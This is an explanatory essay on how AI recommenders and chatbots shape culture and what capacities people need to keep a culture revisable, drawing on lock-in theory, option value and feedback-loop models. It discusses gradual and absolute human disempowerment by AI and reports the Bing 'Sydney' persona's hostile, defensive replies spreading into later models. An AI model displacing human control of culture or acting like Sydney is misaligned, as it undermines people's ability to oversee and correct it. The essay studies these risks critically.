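# What people must keep to be able to change a culture shaped by AI

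## How AI came to produce and select culture, and why changing course is a question

Culture, in the broad sense, is the beliefs, practices, values, arts and media that people learn from one another. It includes recipes, religious rites, novels, slang and the unwritten rules of a workplace. For most of history, people learned it directly from each other, or through books and broadcasts that other people had made and chosen. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do some of the making and choosing. They write and draw, order the posts in a feed, summarise the news and hold conversations about all of it. When AI systems come between people and their culture in these ways, it is called AI mediation. Curation is the part of AI mediation that involves choosing and ordering what people see.

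Scholars have never agreed on what the word "culture" covers. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) traces its meaning from the way of life of a particular people to a much wider set of values, norms, symbols and tools, and cites researchers who think the concept is too incoherent to measure. This breadth matters in practice because a person might object to the direction of a culture's music, manners or politics, and changing course could be easy in one of these and very hard in another.

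### Recommenders and language models

Recommender systems came first. A recommender is software that picks the few items a person will see next from far more than anyone could look through. A typical one records what the person clicks, watches or skips, compares that record with those of other users, estimates how likely the person is to respond to each candidate item, and puts the highest-scoring items at the top. It then adds the person's response to the record and repeats the process. Social media feeds, streaming services and online shops all work roughly like this.

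Companies mostly tune recommender systems for engagement, meaning clicks, viewing time and return visits. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how people and machines affect each other's behaviour, stresses that the rankings both follow people's tastes and shape them. Recommenders also suggest whom to follow or befriend, so they change the social networks through which ideas spread.

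A language model produces text instead of ranking it. Its developers take a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable settings, and adjust those settings using an enormous body of writing until the network predicts well which word or fragment comes next. To write a paragraph, the model predicts one fragment, adds it to the text, and predicts again. Developers then train the model further on people's ratings of its answers to make a chatbot such as ChatGPT. Related models make pictures, music and video. A person who asks a chatbot about a poem or a political quarrel gets a reworking of what other people wrote, which stresses some of it and leaves some out.

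Han and colleagues describe AI as "both a generator and a gatekeeper of culture", and these roles are merging. Google's search page, which used to list pages written by other people, now also shows answers written by AI. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October 2026 that the company is building "one seamless experience" out of its AI answers and traditional results, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026).

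AI assistants have a very large number of users. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September 2026 that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week, according to Engadget's live coverage of the company's developer conference, *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026). A month later Alphabet, Google's parent company, said its Gemini app had more than one billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year before, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. In autumn 2025, Meta had already reported over a billion monthly users for its own assistant. These figures can't be added up to count the people who use AI assistants, because many people use more than one and, as the Polish news report *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* (TVN24) notes, OpenAI counts by the week while its rivals count by the month. The figures also leave out recommenders, which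 anyone who opens a feed is using, and they don't measure how much culture AI makes. The growing share of web pages and songs generated by models is a better guide to that.

### Ideas and their human hosts

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest argument for why this might be hard to undo. It describes how people could lose influence over the economy, the state and culture without any AI system seizing power, because machines take over the work through which people exerted that influence.

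Kulveit and colleagues base their argument about culture on the study of cultural evolution, which treats a culture as a changing population of variants. A variant is any idea, practice, belief or value that one person can pick up from another, such as a proverb, a taboo or a way of baking bread. People come up with variants (variation), pass them on (transmission), and take up some more readily than others (selection), which together change the mix over time. Kulveit and colleagues say that this is only one way to look at culture. It is useful for asking what keeps a practice going, but it leaves out much of what interpretive anthropologists such as Clifford Geertz cared about, which was what a practice means to the people who take part in it.

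Until recently, a practice survived only if people kept it going. A song that nobody sang or wrote down was lost, and a written song still needed readers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that because culture depended on people, variants that helped them, such as craft knowledge, money or ways of settling disputes, tended to spread as the communities that held them prospered. They add that harmful variants also spread, by exploiting psychological weaknesses or through coercion, but those that badly damaged a community tended to disappear when it lost out to others. So culture stayed loosely tied to human welfare even when nobody was trying to keep it that way. People also steer culture deliberately, through teaching, criticism, moderation and what they choose to make.

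It is hard to say how much protection the tie gave. The part of it that limits harm works through the failure of whole communities, which is slow and does not help the people living in them, and Kulveit and colleagues grant that it is far from perfect. They also observe that nobody has ever seen a culture without human hosts. This helps explain why people overlook the tie, but it also leaves no case for comparison, so the claim that culture would go worse without the tie remains an inference from theory.

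The printing press changed how culture spread, the video camera changed how people made it, and web statistics changed how they tracked it, but human minds still had to do the thinking at each step. According to this argument, AI is the first technology that could replace human minds in every role they play in cultural evolution, including as the audience.

A machine that only contributes new cultural variants is no great break from the past. AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol with the help of an unconventional move, which Han and colleagues use as their example of a strategy alien to human culture. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, combined a simulation with an experiment in which participants passed strategies on to one another. Human populations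 could learn, understand and preserve a machine's discovery, provided that it was easy enough to teach and people could recognise its advantage. Humans still passed the strategy on in that experiment, and they kept it because they could see that it worked. Culture's tie to human welfare loosens only when AI systems also take over passing on variants and choosing among them.

Even then, people choose among AI systems when they rate answers during training and when they prefer one company's product to another's, so some human selection continues at the level of the systems, as Han and colleagues point out. But this selection is imprecise, because someone who picks an assistant for its price or its skill at programming also gets whatever leanings it has in history and fiction, probably without considering them.

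### Why AI's part might grow, and what would change

One reason Kulveit and colleagues expect more AI in culture is that AI can supply it cheaply. Few people can get unlimited patience, affection or understanding from others, but AI companions, tutors and therapists can offer something like these to anyone at any hour. AI songs, pictures and stories attract users because they are cheap and personally tailored, even where the best human work is better.

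Another is a lack of what they call cultural antibodies, the wariness that a society builds up after bad experiences. People took decades to grow wary of spam, online radicalisation and addictive feeds. AI brings subtler versions, among them realistic fake video, clever propaganda bots and captivating artificial partners, and it brings them before the wariness has had time to form. (This is really the absence of a brake; it doesn't push anyone towards AI.)

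There are also network effects. The more of other people's conversation, news and entertainment runs through AI, the more an individual loses by staying out. The paper compares this to the law, where people need a lawyer to deal with the system at all. Network effects look like the most serious of the three for anyone who wants to change course later, because many people could want to leave and each find that they would lose too much by leaving on their own.

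Greater use of AI would then change which variants succeed. If AI systems make, pass on and select cultural works, variants that are easy for those systems to process and reproduce gain an advantage, whether or not they benefit people. AI output also enters the training data of later models, which creates a feedback loop. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023 and gave volatile, defensive and sometimes hostile replies. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text went into the training data for later models. Afterwards, a few lines of prompting could bring out Sydney-like behaviour in Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company, without anyone having had to teach it the pattern. Kulveit and colleagues judge the actual harm to be small. People also did much of the spreading,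 because they found Sydney gripping, so the example only partly shows selection by AI.

The other change is speed, which would matter even if human appeal still decided what succeeds. With enough computing power, AI systems can generate and test variants far faster than people. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to produce content that exploits human biases more efficiently, and ideologies that are more extreme and spread more easily. They also expect it to erode customs that developed over centuries to balance competing interests, and to leave people less time to learn to resist any of this. These are forecasts, and the nearest thing to evidence is the record of feeds that companies have already made hard to put down through constant testing.

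*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual AI catastrophe scenarios such as the one in *Gradual Disempowerment*, finds that they share an assumption of uninterrupted technological progress. That is a fair description, but nearly two years after *Gradual Disempowerment* came out, there is little sign of an interruption. The assumption that capable machines will displace people from cultural roles instead of working beside them is probably shakier. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how chatbot users lose power in particular real-world conversations, suggests that whether AI displaces people or works beside them may matter less than it seems. People will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win because they are more efficient, while their output drifts from what people working without AI would value,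 important cultural work can move away from human values even with a person nominally in charge of it.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In the relative kind, culture made by and for people flourishes but becomes marginal. They compare this to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America today, whose artists have better tools, wider audiences and stronger links between communities than before, but whose cultures have little influence on the states around them. AI systems would make most works, still for human audiences, and people would encounter them through AI intermediaries. Human creators would serve niche markets or direct AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues do not call this outcome obviously bad, but it would leave people far less able to steer culture.

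In the extreme case, absolute disempowerment, culture moves too fast for people to follow, or AI systems use people as a resource in cultural battles those people barely understand. An ideology that needs no human adherents to survive could also harm people more than any past ideology, because it would not die out with its victims.

The relative case is more useful for thinking about changing course. People in it are comfortable and may be well entertained, but they could still come to dislike where things are going. Whether they would is uncertain, because culture forms the preferences by which people judge it. Kulveit and colleagues raise this complication in a footnote, and *Memetic Capture* (2026), a policy paper that builds on theirs, makes it central. It argues that culture is where people form the values with which they govern the economy and the state, so a distortion in culture spreads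 to both. It presents the effect of social media algorithms on elections and public trust as proof that this is already happening, but the only source it cites for this large claim is a book chapter from 2014.

### What a reversal would need

The abstract of *Gradual Disempowerment* warns of an "effectively irreversible" loss of human influence. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) kept the phrase in *Position*, the version published at a machine-learning conference that July. The paper argues that societies have recovered from terrible institutions partly because those institutions depended on human participation, which left people some influence and meant that the institutions collapsed when they failed people badly enough. Without that participation, societies would lose their usual means of correction.

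Kulveit and colleagues think people can still intervene, and they propose ways to measure human influence, limits on what AI systems may decide or own, faster democratic processes, and AI delegates to argue for people's interests. These are mostly ways to prevent or slow the loss of human influence. They don't list what people would need to have kept in order to reverse it, so it is hard to tell whether "irreversible" is the right word. A culture might drift a long way and remain revisable, meaning that people could still change its course soon enough to matter and without unbearable sacrifice.

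Five capacities plausibly belong on the list of what people must keep. A capacity here is something that people or their institutions can do now, as opposed to a right on paper or works in an archive. Independent creative production is the ability to make songs, stories, images and arguments without relying on AI, which gives people an alternative. Literacy and critical skills let people read, compare and judge for themselves, and so notice what they object to. In deliberative forums, from citizens' assemblies to local associations, people can discover that others share their objections and work out what they want instead. Creators have economic leverage as long as AI companies, publishers or platforms need something that creators can withhold. Channels that AI does not filter let people find works and one another without an AI system outside their control choosing or ordering what they see,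 although every channel involves some selection by somebody.

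## What it means for a culture to be revisable

A feature of a culture is revisable by a group of people, within a given time and with given resources, if the group could deliberately change the feature's present course within those limits and without needing the consent of the systems it wants to change. The definition specifies the feature, group, time and resources because somebody can nearly always change something, given long enough, so asking only whether people can change their culture is too vague.

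The definition specifies a feature because parts of a culture can change separately. A country might be able to change how its schools teach history within ten years but not know how to change what its teenagers find funny. The definition specifies a group because a government or a company may be able to make a change that nobody else can. Cost includes money, lost friends, lost work and the loss of whatever was good about the old arrangement. The time limit excludes changes that come only after the people who wanted them have died.

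Software doesn't consent to anything, so in practice the condition about consent means that people must be able to make a change without relying on the cooperation of the AI system in question or the company that operates it. A parliament has this capacity if it can order the owner of a feed to alter it and can enforce the order, but users who need the owner's agreement do not. People may use other AI systems to help them, because the condition concerns only the ones they are trying to change.

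Revisability differs from reversibility, the ability to return to an earlier state. People who dislike how their culture has turned out may want something new, and often they could not go back if they tried. A culture can also change without being revisable. Slang, memes and ranking formulas change constantly while hardly anyone steers them, and fast drift can make steering harder because what people object to is gone by the time they agree on the objection.

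Diversity, the range of different works and ideas in circulation, helps people revise a culture by keeping alternatives available, but it doesn't ensure that they can revise it. A recommender could serve a million niches, each to its own audience, without anyone in those audiences being able to change how it sorts them. A uniform practice can also be revisable, as when a whole country shares a single spelling standard that its education ministry could change next year.

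### A dead language, a spelling reform and a recommender

Suppose the last fluent speaker of a language dies and leaves behind a grammar, a dictionary and two hundred hours of recordings. Nobody can now hold a conversation in the language. If the speaker's grandchildren want it back in their homes, they will have to learn it from the archive, raise children in it and invent words for everything that has appeared since the recordings. With the archive's help, they might manage this in two or three generations. They would not be speaking their grandparents' language, so this would not be a strict reversal, but they would have changed the culture's course. This feature of the culture is therefore not revisable within ten years, but it may be within sixty.

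A ministry and publishers acting together can revise spelling over roughly the length of a child's schooling. The ministry publishes new rules, schools teach them and publishers follow. An individual can hardly revise spelling at all, because someone who adopts a better spelling alone just looks careless.

When one recommender dominates, the company that owns it can change what hundreds of millions of people see first within hours. A user who leaves on their own loses the benefits of a large network and changes nothing for those who stay. The company can therefore easily revise the ranking while its users barely can, but this difference is easy to miss because the ranking changes constantly.

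A rival might still displace the whole system. *W. Brian Arthur*, a Santa Fe Institute page about the economist, gives Facebook's victory over Myspace as a case where one company gets ahead, partly by chance, and then pulls further ahead without necessarily being the best. But Myspace had been the larger network before Facebook overtook it, so the example also shows that a dominant position can end. Market share alone is therefore poor evidence of lock-in, the state in which one set of ideas or practices dominates and alternatives can no longer displace it.

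### Why earlier choices persist

Economists worked out much of the theory of lock-in by studying machines. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, called a sequence of changes path-dependent if remote events, including accidents, can have an important influence on the eventual outcome. His example was the typewriter keyboard. In the 1860s and 1870s Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his typewriter to stop its typebars from jamming, and Remington put the machine into production. At the start of the 1880s the United States had perhaps 5,000 of these typewriters. Rival machines didn't jam in the same way and had more sensible layouts, including one whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70 per cent of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

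David traced QWERTY's persistence to touch typing, which teachers developed for Remington's keyboard in the late 1880s. Typists' skills had to match the machines in offices. Each additional QWERTY typist made a QWERTY machine a better purchase, and each additional machine made the skill more worth learning. Retraining typists was expensive and changing keyboards was cheap, so manufacturers adapted the machines to the typists. Much of culture works the same way. Texts, institutions and habits have to fit one another, many practices gain value as more people share them, and things learned young are hard to unlearn.

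Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) turned the idea into a general model of adoption, and Puffert's *Path Dependence* gives a numerical version. Technique A gives its first adopter a payoff of 10, which rises by 1 for every ten people who have already adopted it. Technique B starts at 4 but rises by 3 for every ten. Each newcomer compares the current payoffs and chooses A. After ninety adoptions, A's payoff is 19. B's would have been 31 with the same number of adoptions, but a newcomer who tried it now would still get 4. Fifty newcomers in a row would have to choose B and accept a lower payoff before B's payoff matched A's. Each newcomer could therefore sensibly choose A even if everyone knew that B was better in the long run.

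In the working paper *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) imagined an island where cars arrive before any rule about which side of the road to use. Once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, everyone joins it, and small rewards to individual drivers for switching would achieve nothing. He called an outcome flexible only if an arbitrarily small change in the payoffs could still affect later choices. Revisability is broader, because an outcome that no individual can change may still be revisable by people who can act together. Sweden moved its traffic from the left to the right overnight in 1967 because its government could tell everybody to switch at once.

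Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, the best-known critics of this literature, similarly argued, as Puffert recounts, that people with foresight and some means of coordination need not get stuck. The owner of technique B, for example, could sell it below cost to early adopters and recover the loss later. They also found that David's keyboard story relied on dubious experiments, and that in better studies the rival Dvorak layout had an advantage of two to six per cent at most. Kay (2013), in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, judges QWERTY and its foreign relatives highly efficient for the needs and machines they came from.

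So QWERTY is a weak example of people stuck with something bad. But the mechanism doesn't depend on that example, and the critics' remedy is less likely to work in culture. It requires somebody who owns the better alternative and can profit from promoting it, and nobody owns a more generous way of arguing about politics. Liebowitz and Margolis add that if a remedy's costs would exceed its benefits, the existing outcome is efficient. That may be right as accounting, but people who want to change course will still want to know how those costs became so high and whether anyone could have kept them low.

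Meanings can become fixed in a similar way. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) uses "interpretive lock-in" for cases where an early reading of an ambiguous concept becomes the default. If chatbots keep giving the same account of what counts as fair or hateful, people absorb it, institutions build routines on it, and the question becomes hard to reopen. The paper compares this with courts, where precedent binds later judges even though the law has to leave room for dispute. Some resistance to revision is useful, since few people would want just anyone to be able to change the rules of a fair trial within a week.

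Hysteresis, a narrower idea than path dependence, means that an effect persists after its cause has gone. A steel needle, for example, stays magnetic after the magnet is removed. In an experiment on the social network X, switching people to the algorithmic feed shifted their political views, but switching others off it produced no comparable shift in the opposite direction. Banning or shutting down whatever changed a culture may therefore leave the change in place. Ideas can show hysteresis too. In a later defence of path dependence, David attributed economists' resistance to historical explanations to "sunk cost hysteresis".

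### Collingridge's dilemma

Acting early to avoid expensive late changes is also hard, as David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people could easily control it, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become expensive and slow. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) relays Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 the car's design was still easy to change, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution it would cause. Later the damage was clear, but so many other technologies had developed around the car that changing it meant changing them too.

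Collingridge thought prediction hopeless and advised people to make decisions that are easy to correct, which he called corrigible. A decision is corrigible if a mistake would be discovered quickly and cheaply, do little damage in the meantime and cost little to fix. This is close to revisability for a single decision, and it usefully adds that somebody has to discover the mistake. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, highlight his related advice to keep several options open. They also point out that a system of many small units leaves more room for manoeuvre than one that depends on a few very large ones.

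Croy objects that corrigibility costs money and that Collingridge gives no way of knowing how much of it is worth paying for. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could work out what monitoring it would cost, and the errors that flexibility protects against might turn out to be trivial. He concludes that prediction comes in degrees, and that developers should make sure some of the options they pursue are corrigible, but not necessarily all. This seems right, and it also asks less of a culture. People don't need to keep every old practice going, as long as they keep enough working alternatives to switch to.

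AI doesn't fit neatly into either stage. Chatbots are only a few years old and researchers still disagree about their effects, but they are already in mass use, so people may face a technology that is both poorly understood and hard to change. Culture also shapes the preferences people use to judge it, whereas smog didn't damage anyone's ability to recognise smog.

### What the ability to change course is worth

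Environmental economics partly answers Croy's question about how much to give up for flexibility. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and work by Claude Henry from the same year examine decisions that people cannot undo, such as building on wild land. Their reasoning also applies to a small example about culture.

Suppose a society can adopt an arrangement, such as AI companions for lonely people, for two periods. It has a 0.6 probability of turning out well, yielding +10 in each period, and a 0.4 probability of turning out badly, yielding −10 in each. Nobody knows which beforehand, but it becomes clear in the first period.

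Suppose an arrangement has a 60% chance of being good, worth 10 in each of two periods, and a 40% chance of being bad, worth −10 in each. If adoption is irreversible, each period is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, for a total of 4. If people can drop the arrangement after one period without any loss, the first period is still worth 2. In the second, they keep a good arrangement, for 10, and drop a bad one, for 0, which is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. The total is now 8, so revisability is worth 4, even though people will probably never use it.

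Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula. Option value is the expected result of choosing after learning how things turned out, minus the result of making the best choice on the averages alone:

option value = E[max(keep, drop)] − max(E[keep], E[drop])

E is the expected value, which in the example is 6 − 2 = 4. It can't be negative, because people can always ignore information that doesn't help them. The arithmetic is the same as in Arrow and Fisher's original problem, though there the option was to postpone development and here it is to abandon something already under way.

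Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time whether or not anyone developed a piece of land. But people mostly learn what a cultural practice does by living with it, so waiting may teach them little. In such cases, a trial that people can actually end can be better than a delay.

Changing the numbers shows how much each term in the definition of revisability matters. If people lose 5 by dropping a bad arrangement, the option to drop it is worth 0.4 × (10 − 5) = 2. If they lose 10, or if dropping it takes the whole of the second period, the option is worth nothing. It is also worth nothing if people cannot tell that the arrangement went badly, because they would have no reason to drop it and their expected value would again be 4. If people lose nothing by dropping a bad arrangement but recognise only half of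 the bad ones, they gain 2. If they also drop a third of the good ones by mistake, they lose 2, which cancels the gain.

A society that trusted these figures should pay up to 4 in advance to keep its exit open. Nobody has such figures for AI and culture, so we can't use the example to decide how much to spend. But it does show that money spent on keeping exits open is wasted unless people also keep the judgement to use them.

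*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026), a theoretical paper, describes how people might lose that judgement. It adapts Arthur's model so that a person's payoff from delegating to AI is the quality of the results divided by the effort they take, plus a bonus that grows with the number of other people who delegate. Quality falls as more people delegate, because errors spread undetected and people lose practice in evaluating results. The saved effort and the bonus can outweigh that fall for a long time, so each person may benefit from continuing to delegate while the collective result gets worse.

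### A model of people and an AI learning from each other

Lock-in can also arise when nobody would lose anything by switching. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models how this could result from people and AI systems learning from each other.

One AI and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number. At each step, every person takes a noisy measurement and averages it with all their earlier ones to form a private belief, which becomes steadily more precise. Each person also has an overall belief, which the AI can see. The AI combines these overall beliefs, giving each a weight λ1, and broadcasts the result. Each person then gives the broadcast a weight λ2 and combines it with their private belief to form the overall belief the AI sees next. A weight of 1 means treating another's belief as being as reliable as one's own, and a weight of 0 means ignoring it.

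The error in this process is double counting. What the AI broadcasts to a person includes that person's own earlier belief, mixed with everyone else's, but the person treats it as independent evidence and grows more confident. The AI then learns from the inflated confidence and broadcasts again.

What happens next depends on how much of an increase in the AI's confidence comes back to it through people. Suppose the AI's confidence rises by one unit. Each of the N − 1 people adopts a fraction λ2 of that increase, and the AI takes back a fraction λ1 of each person's share, so (N − 1)λ1λ2 units return. With a hundred people (N = 101), λ1 = 0.2 and λ2 = 0.04, this comes to 0.8 units. Each further round returns 0.8 times as much as the one before, so the original unit grows to 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5. The group is more confident than it should be, but it still converges on the truth as measurements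 accumulate.

If λ2 is 0.06 instead, the figure is 1.2 and each echo is stronger than the last. Confidence then grows exponentially while the precision of people's own measurements grows only linearly, so new evidence counts for less and less. The earliest measurements have been fed back the most times, and their random errors determine what everyone ends up believing, much as early accidents do in Arthur's model. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group reaches the truth with probability one if (N − 1)λ1λ2 is at most 1, and with probability zero if it exceeds 1. In their numerical runs at 1.1, every run settled on a false value.

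The result looks alarming because a weight of 0.06 is not much trust. We can't conclude from the formula that a billion users would make lock-in certain, though, because the weights would change. Qiu and colleagues note that people discount large groups, so a poll of five million may influence a reader less than a talk with five friends.

### Simulated opinions and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues then tested the idea on opinions expressed in words. They had a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, play 100 people with views on topics from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The same model also played an expert authority, whose opinions in fact came from the group. Each simulated person repeatedly consulted the authority and updated their opinion. On all four topics, opinions bunched near one end of the scale. Views on whether US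 Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had betrayed her own ideals by not retiring began divided, with an average near the middle, and ended clustered tightly around 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

These simulations are weak evidence about people. One model played every part, the researchers told the simulated people how far to trust the authority, and nobody received new facts. The simulations therefore can't show whether the agreement would have withstood contrary evidence, which separates lock-in from ordinary consensus.

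To study real behaviour, the researchers used WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over about a year. They extracted concepts from the conversations, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured how widely the concepts in users' messages were spread across it. They were most interested in the 2.5 per cent of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion.

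If talking to the chatbot narrows people's ideas, the spread of those ideas should shrink over time. It shrank in conversations with GPT-4 but grew in conversations with GPT-3.5. If retraining on human data drives the narrowing, the trend should also turn downwards whenever the website switched to a newer version of a model. On the main measure, it did at all three switches the researchers could test, though the other measures did not match this for the last GPT-3.5 update. Among the most active 1 per cent of users, whom the researchers also followed individually, diversity was lower after updates on all six measures, but only two of the differences were statistically significant.

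Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they don't know why the drops occur. An update might simply change what people use a chatbot for. A narrower range of topics also doesn't show that people hold their beliefs more firmly, let alone that those beliefs are false. The conversations date from the time of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, when far fewer people used chatbots. The findings are a reason to look for the loop in newer data, but they provide little basis for estimating its strength.

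### What the model leaves out

In the version of the model with an AI, people never talk to each other. The general theorem allows them to, but conversation alone doesn't help, because any extra trust between people gives confidence another way to circulate and can only bring the group closer to the threshold. Conversation helps if people say where they got a belief, because a listener who hears that a claim came from the chatbot has a reason not to count it twice. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026), language models that had learned to distinguish new evidence from relayed copies of old evidence produced less amplification in a simulated loop.

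Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, include human conversation from the start. In their model errors spread from person to person, the AI adds errors of its own and then retrains on what people believe, and people remove a share δ of the error in each round by checking or forgetting. Errors die out only if one overall amplification factor stays below one. When no regulator filters the AI's output, their equations imply this condition:

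(1 − δ) × [(1 − μ)α + μ] < 1

Here μ is the share of information that people get from AI, and α is the factor by which talk and resharing magnify an error. If people get 30 per cent of their information from AI and resharing magnifies errors by a fifth, they have to remove about an eighth of the error in every round. If they remove less, small mistakes grow even when nobody intends to mislead.

The AI in Qiu and colleagues' example also has no independent source of truth. Real systems can run a program to see if it works, or check a proof by computer. Qiu and colleagues list abilities that AI gains independently of people, along with human fact-checking, as forces against lock-in, but leave open how strong they are. Such abilities help most where answers can be checked, which excludes much of culture, such as judging which songs deserve to last. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*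 (2026) does model values, and finds that when they lock in among the best-connected members of a network, the effect on everyone else is disproportionately large.

The design of the AI also matters. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models people who listen both to each other and to an AI trained on everyone's current beliefs. Some training weights reliably improve on having no AI across different kinds of society if the AI updates slowly enough, but no workable range of weights does if it updates too quickly. Separate local systems, each trained on people who know a particular topic, improve learning in every setting modeled, and replacing them with one global system worsens learning on at least one topic. This is a more formal version of Collingridge's preference for many small units.

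In Qiu and colleagues' model, lock-in lasts only as long as people's trust in the AI, although they formally define it as "irreversible". If people cut the weight they gave the AI from 0.06 to 0.04 after a false belief had set in, their old confidence would shrink by a fifth on every round trip through the loop. Their own measurements would keep accumulating, and the group would eventually arrive at the truth, though this would take longer the longer the loop had been running. If they stopped listening to the AI altogether, they would recover at once, because everyone in the model keeps taking measurements and has a private tally that no broadcast can alter. Few people have a similar record for their beliefs about history, manners or what makes a good song.

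## The argument that revision depends on human capacities

The claim that people must keep certain capacities if they are to revise a culture shaped by AI rests on four premises:

1. A culture shaped by AI may go wrong in ways that people see only later, so being able to change it is worth something.
2. Changing a culture's course takes five steps: noticing a fault, having an alternative, agreeing on it, making institutions comply, and spreading the change.
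3. People must be able to take these steps without relying on the systems they want to change.
4. AI mediation can erode people's ability to take them.

If all four premises are true, people can lose something of value through AI mediation, and they have a reason to protect whatever abilities the steps require. The argument leaves open how strong that reason is. The claim about erosion has to be tested against evidence, and it may be true of only some abilities. The other three premises face objections that measurement alone won't settle.

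### Faults that people see only later

Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, gives two reasons to think that any society, however well-meaning, is probably doing serious wrong without knowing it. One is that nearly every earlier society had moral blind spots, and most thought well of themselves anyway. The Romans, for example, were proud of having abolished human sacrifice while they kept slaves and crucified people. It would be odd if the present generation were the first to get everything right.

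The other reason is that small chances of error add up across many practices. Suppose someone considers fifteen practices, such as the treatment of prisoners, farm animals and the world's poor, and is 95 per cent confident that each one isn't catastrophically wrong. If the fifteen judgements are independent, the chance that all are right is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46 per cent. Williams thinks the true figure is lower, because the real list is much longer and some of the possible mistakes are opposites, such as punishing criminals too harshly and too leniently.

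The assumption of independence matters, though, because judgements that come from a single moral outlook tend to be right or wrong together. That raises the chance that all of them are right, but a mistaken outlook would produce many errors at once. If most people in a culture discussed their opinions with the same few AI systems, their judgements would probably become less independent.

Williams assumes there are moral facts that a whole society can get wrong. The premise requires only that people may later reject something they now accept, which a relativist can grant.

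The philosopher William MacAskill draws a similar lesson for the very long run. Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* quotes his hope for a "long reflection", perhaps lasting centuries, in which humanity would keep its options open and work out what a flourishing society looks like before doing anything irreversible. He accepts that humanity might lock in values at the end. Williams's historical argument is a reason to doubt that people could tell when they had reached the end, since earlier societies were confident too.

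### Some things should be hard to revise

Almost nobody wants society to reconsider its rejection of slavery every ten years, and anyone whose freedom depends on that rejection has good reason to want it as fixed as possible.

International law fixes the ban on slavery about as firmly as law can, but states can still change it together. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, lists the prohibition of slavery as a peremptory norm in its *Draft conclusions on identification and legal consequences of peremptory norms* (2022). Such a norm binds every state, and any treaty that conflicts with it is void. Only a later norm of the same standing can modify it, and a very large and representative majority of states must accept the new norm.

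Congress passed the Corwin Amendment to the US Constitution in 1861, while southern states were seceding to protect slavery. If enough states had ratified it, the federal government would have lost any power to abolish slavery, and no later amendment could have restored that power. Williams argues that even slavery's defenders should have opposed this, because they might have turned out to be wrong. He also criticises Prohibition, which wrote a ban on alcohol into the Constitution, so later legislators who had seen its effects needed a supermajority to end it. He would prefer laws that expire unless people who have lived under them choose to renew them.

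People can make something very hard to revise without making it impossible, but they may still use their ability to revise a culture to make it worse. Segregationists as well as abolitionists have used newspapers, meetings and boycotts. One reply is that having the ability to revise something doesn't mean using it. A society that could bring back slavery never has to, and the same ability lets it undo revisions that turn out badly. The option-value arithmetic supports this reply, since the value of an option is never negative.

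But that arithmetic assumes a single decision-maker who drops an arrangement only when something else would be better. A society has groups with opposed interests, and an option that one group holds can threaten another. The reply therefore supports keeping a culture revisable in general, but it doesn't settle which parts should be hard to revise, how hard, or who should decide.

Williams points out that a wrong continues until people stop it, however well prepared they are to do so. He also admits that measures meant to speed up correction could need reversing. His own suggestions include giving up some privacy so that researchers can collect more social data, and reorganising schools around the most talented children, either of which a later generation might well want to undo.

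### Five steps from a fault to a new practice

People did change course in the British campaign against slavery. Antislavery feeling was already widespread by the 1780s, according to *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Asterisk's interview with the historian Christopher Brown. Anyone who thought about slavery could see that it was wrong, but could also see it as the way the world works. Campaigners published pamphlets, collected petitions and persuaded households to give up sugar grown by enslaved people. War with revolutionary France then made reformers look dangerous and delayed them for years. Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807 and slavery itself in 1833, and the navy spent decades suppressing other nations' slave trade, as HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) recounts.

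Literacy and critical skills help people notice a fault more than other capacities do, but people who have them can still miss one. John Newton, the slave-ship captain who later became a clergyman and wrote "Amazing Grace", was literate and devout but had no scruples about his trade. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* says he looked back on it in horror only once abolitionists had begun to challenge it seriously. He needed other people to object first, so the steps don't have to come in order.

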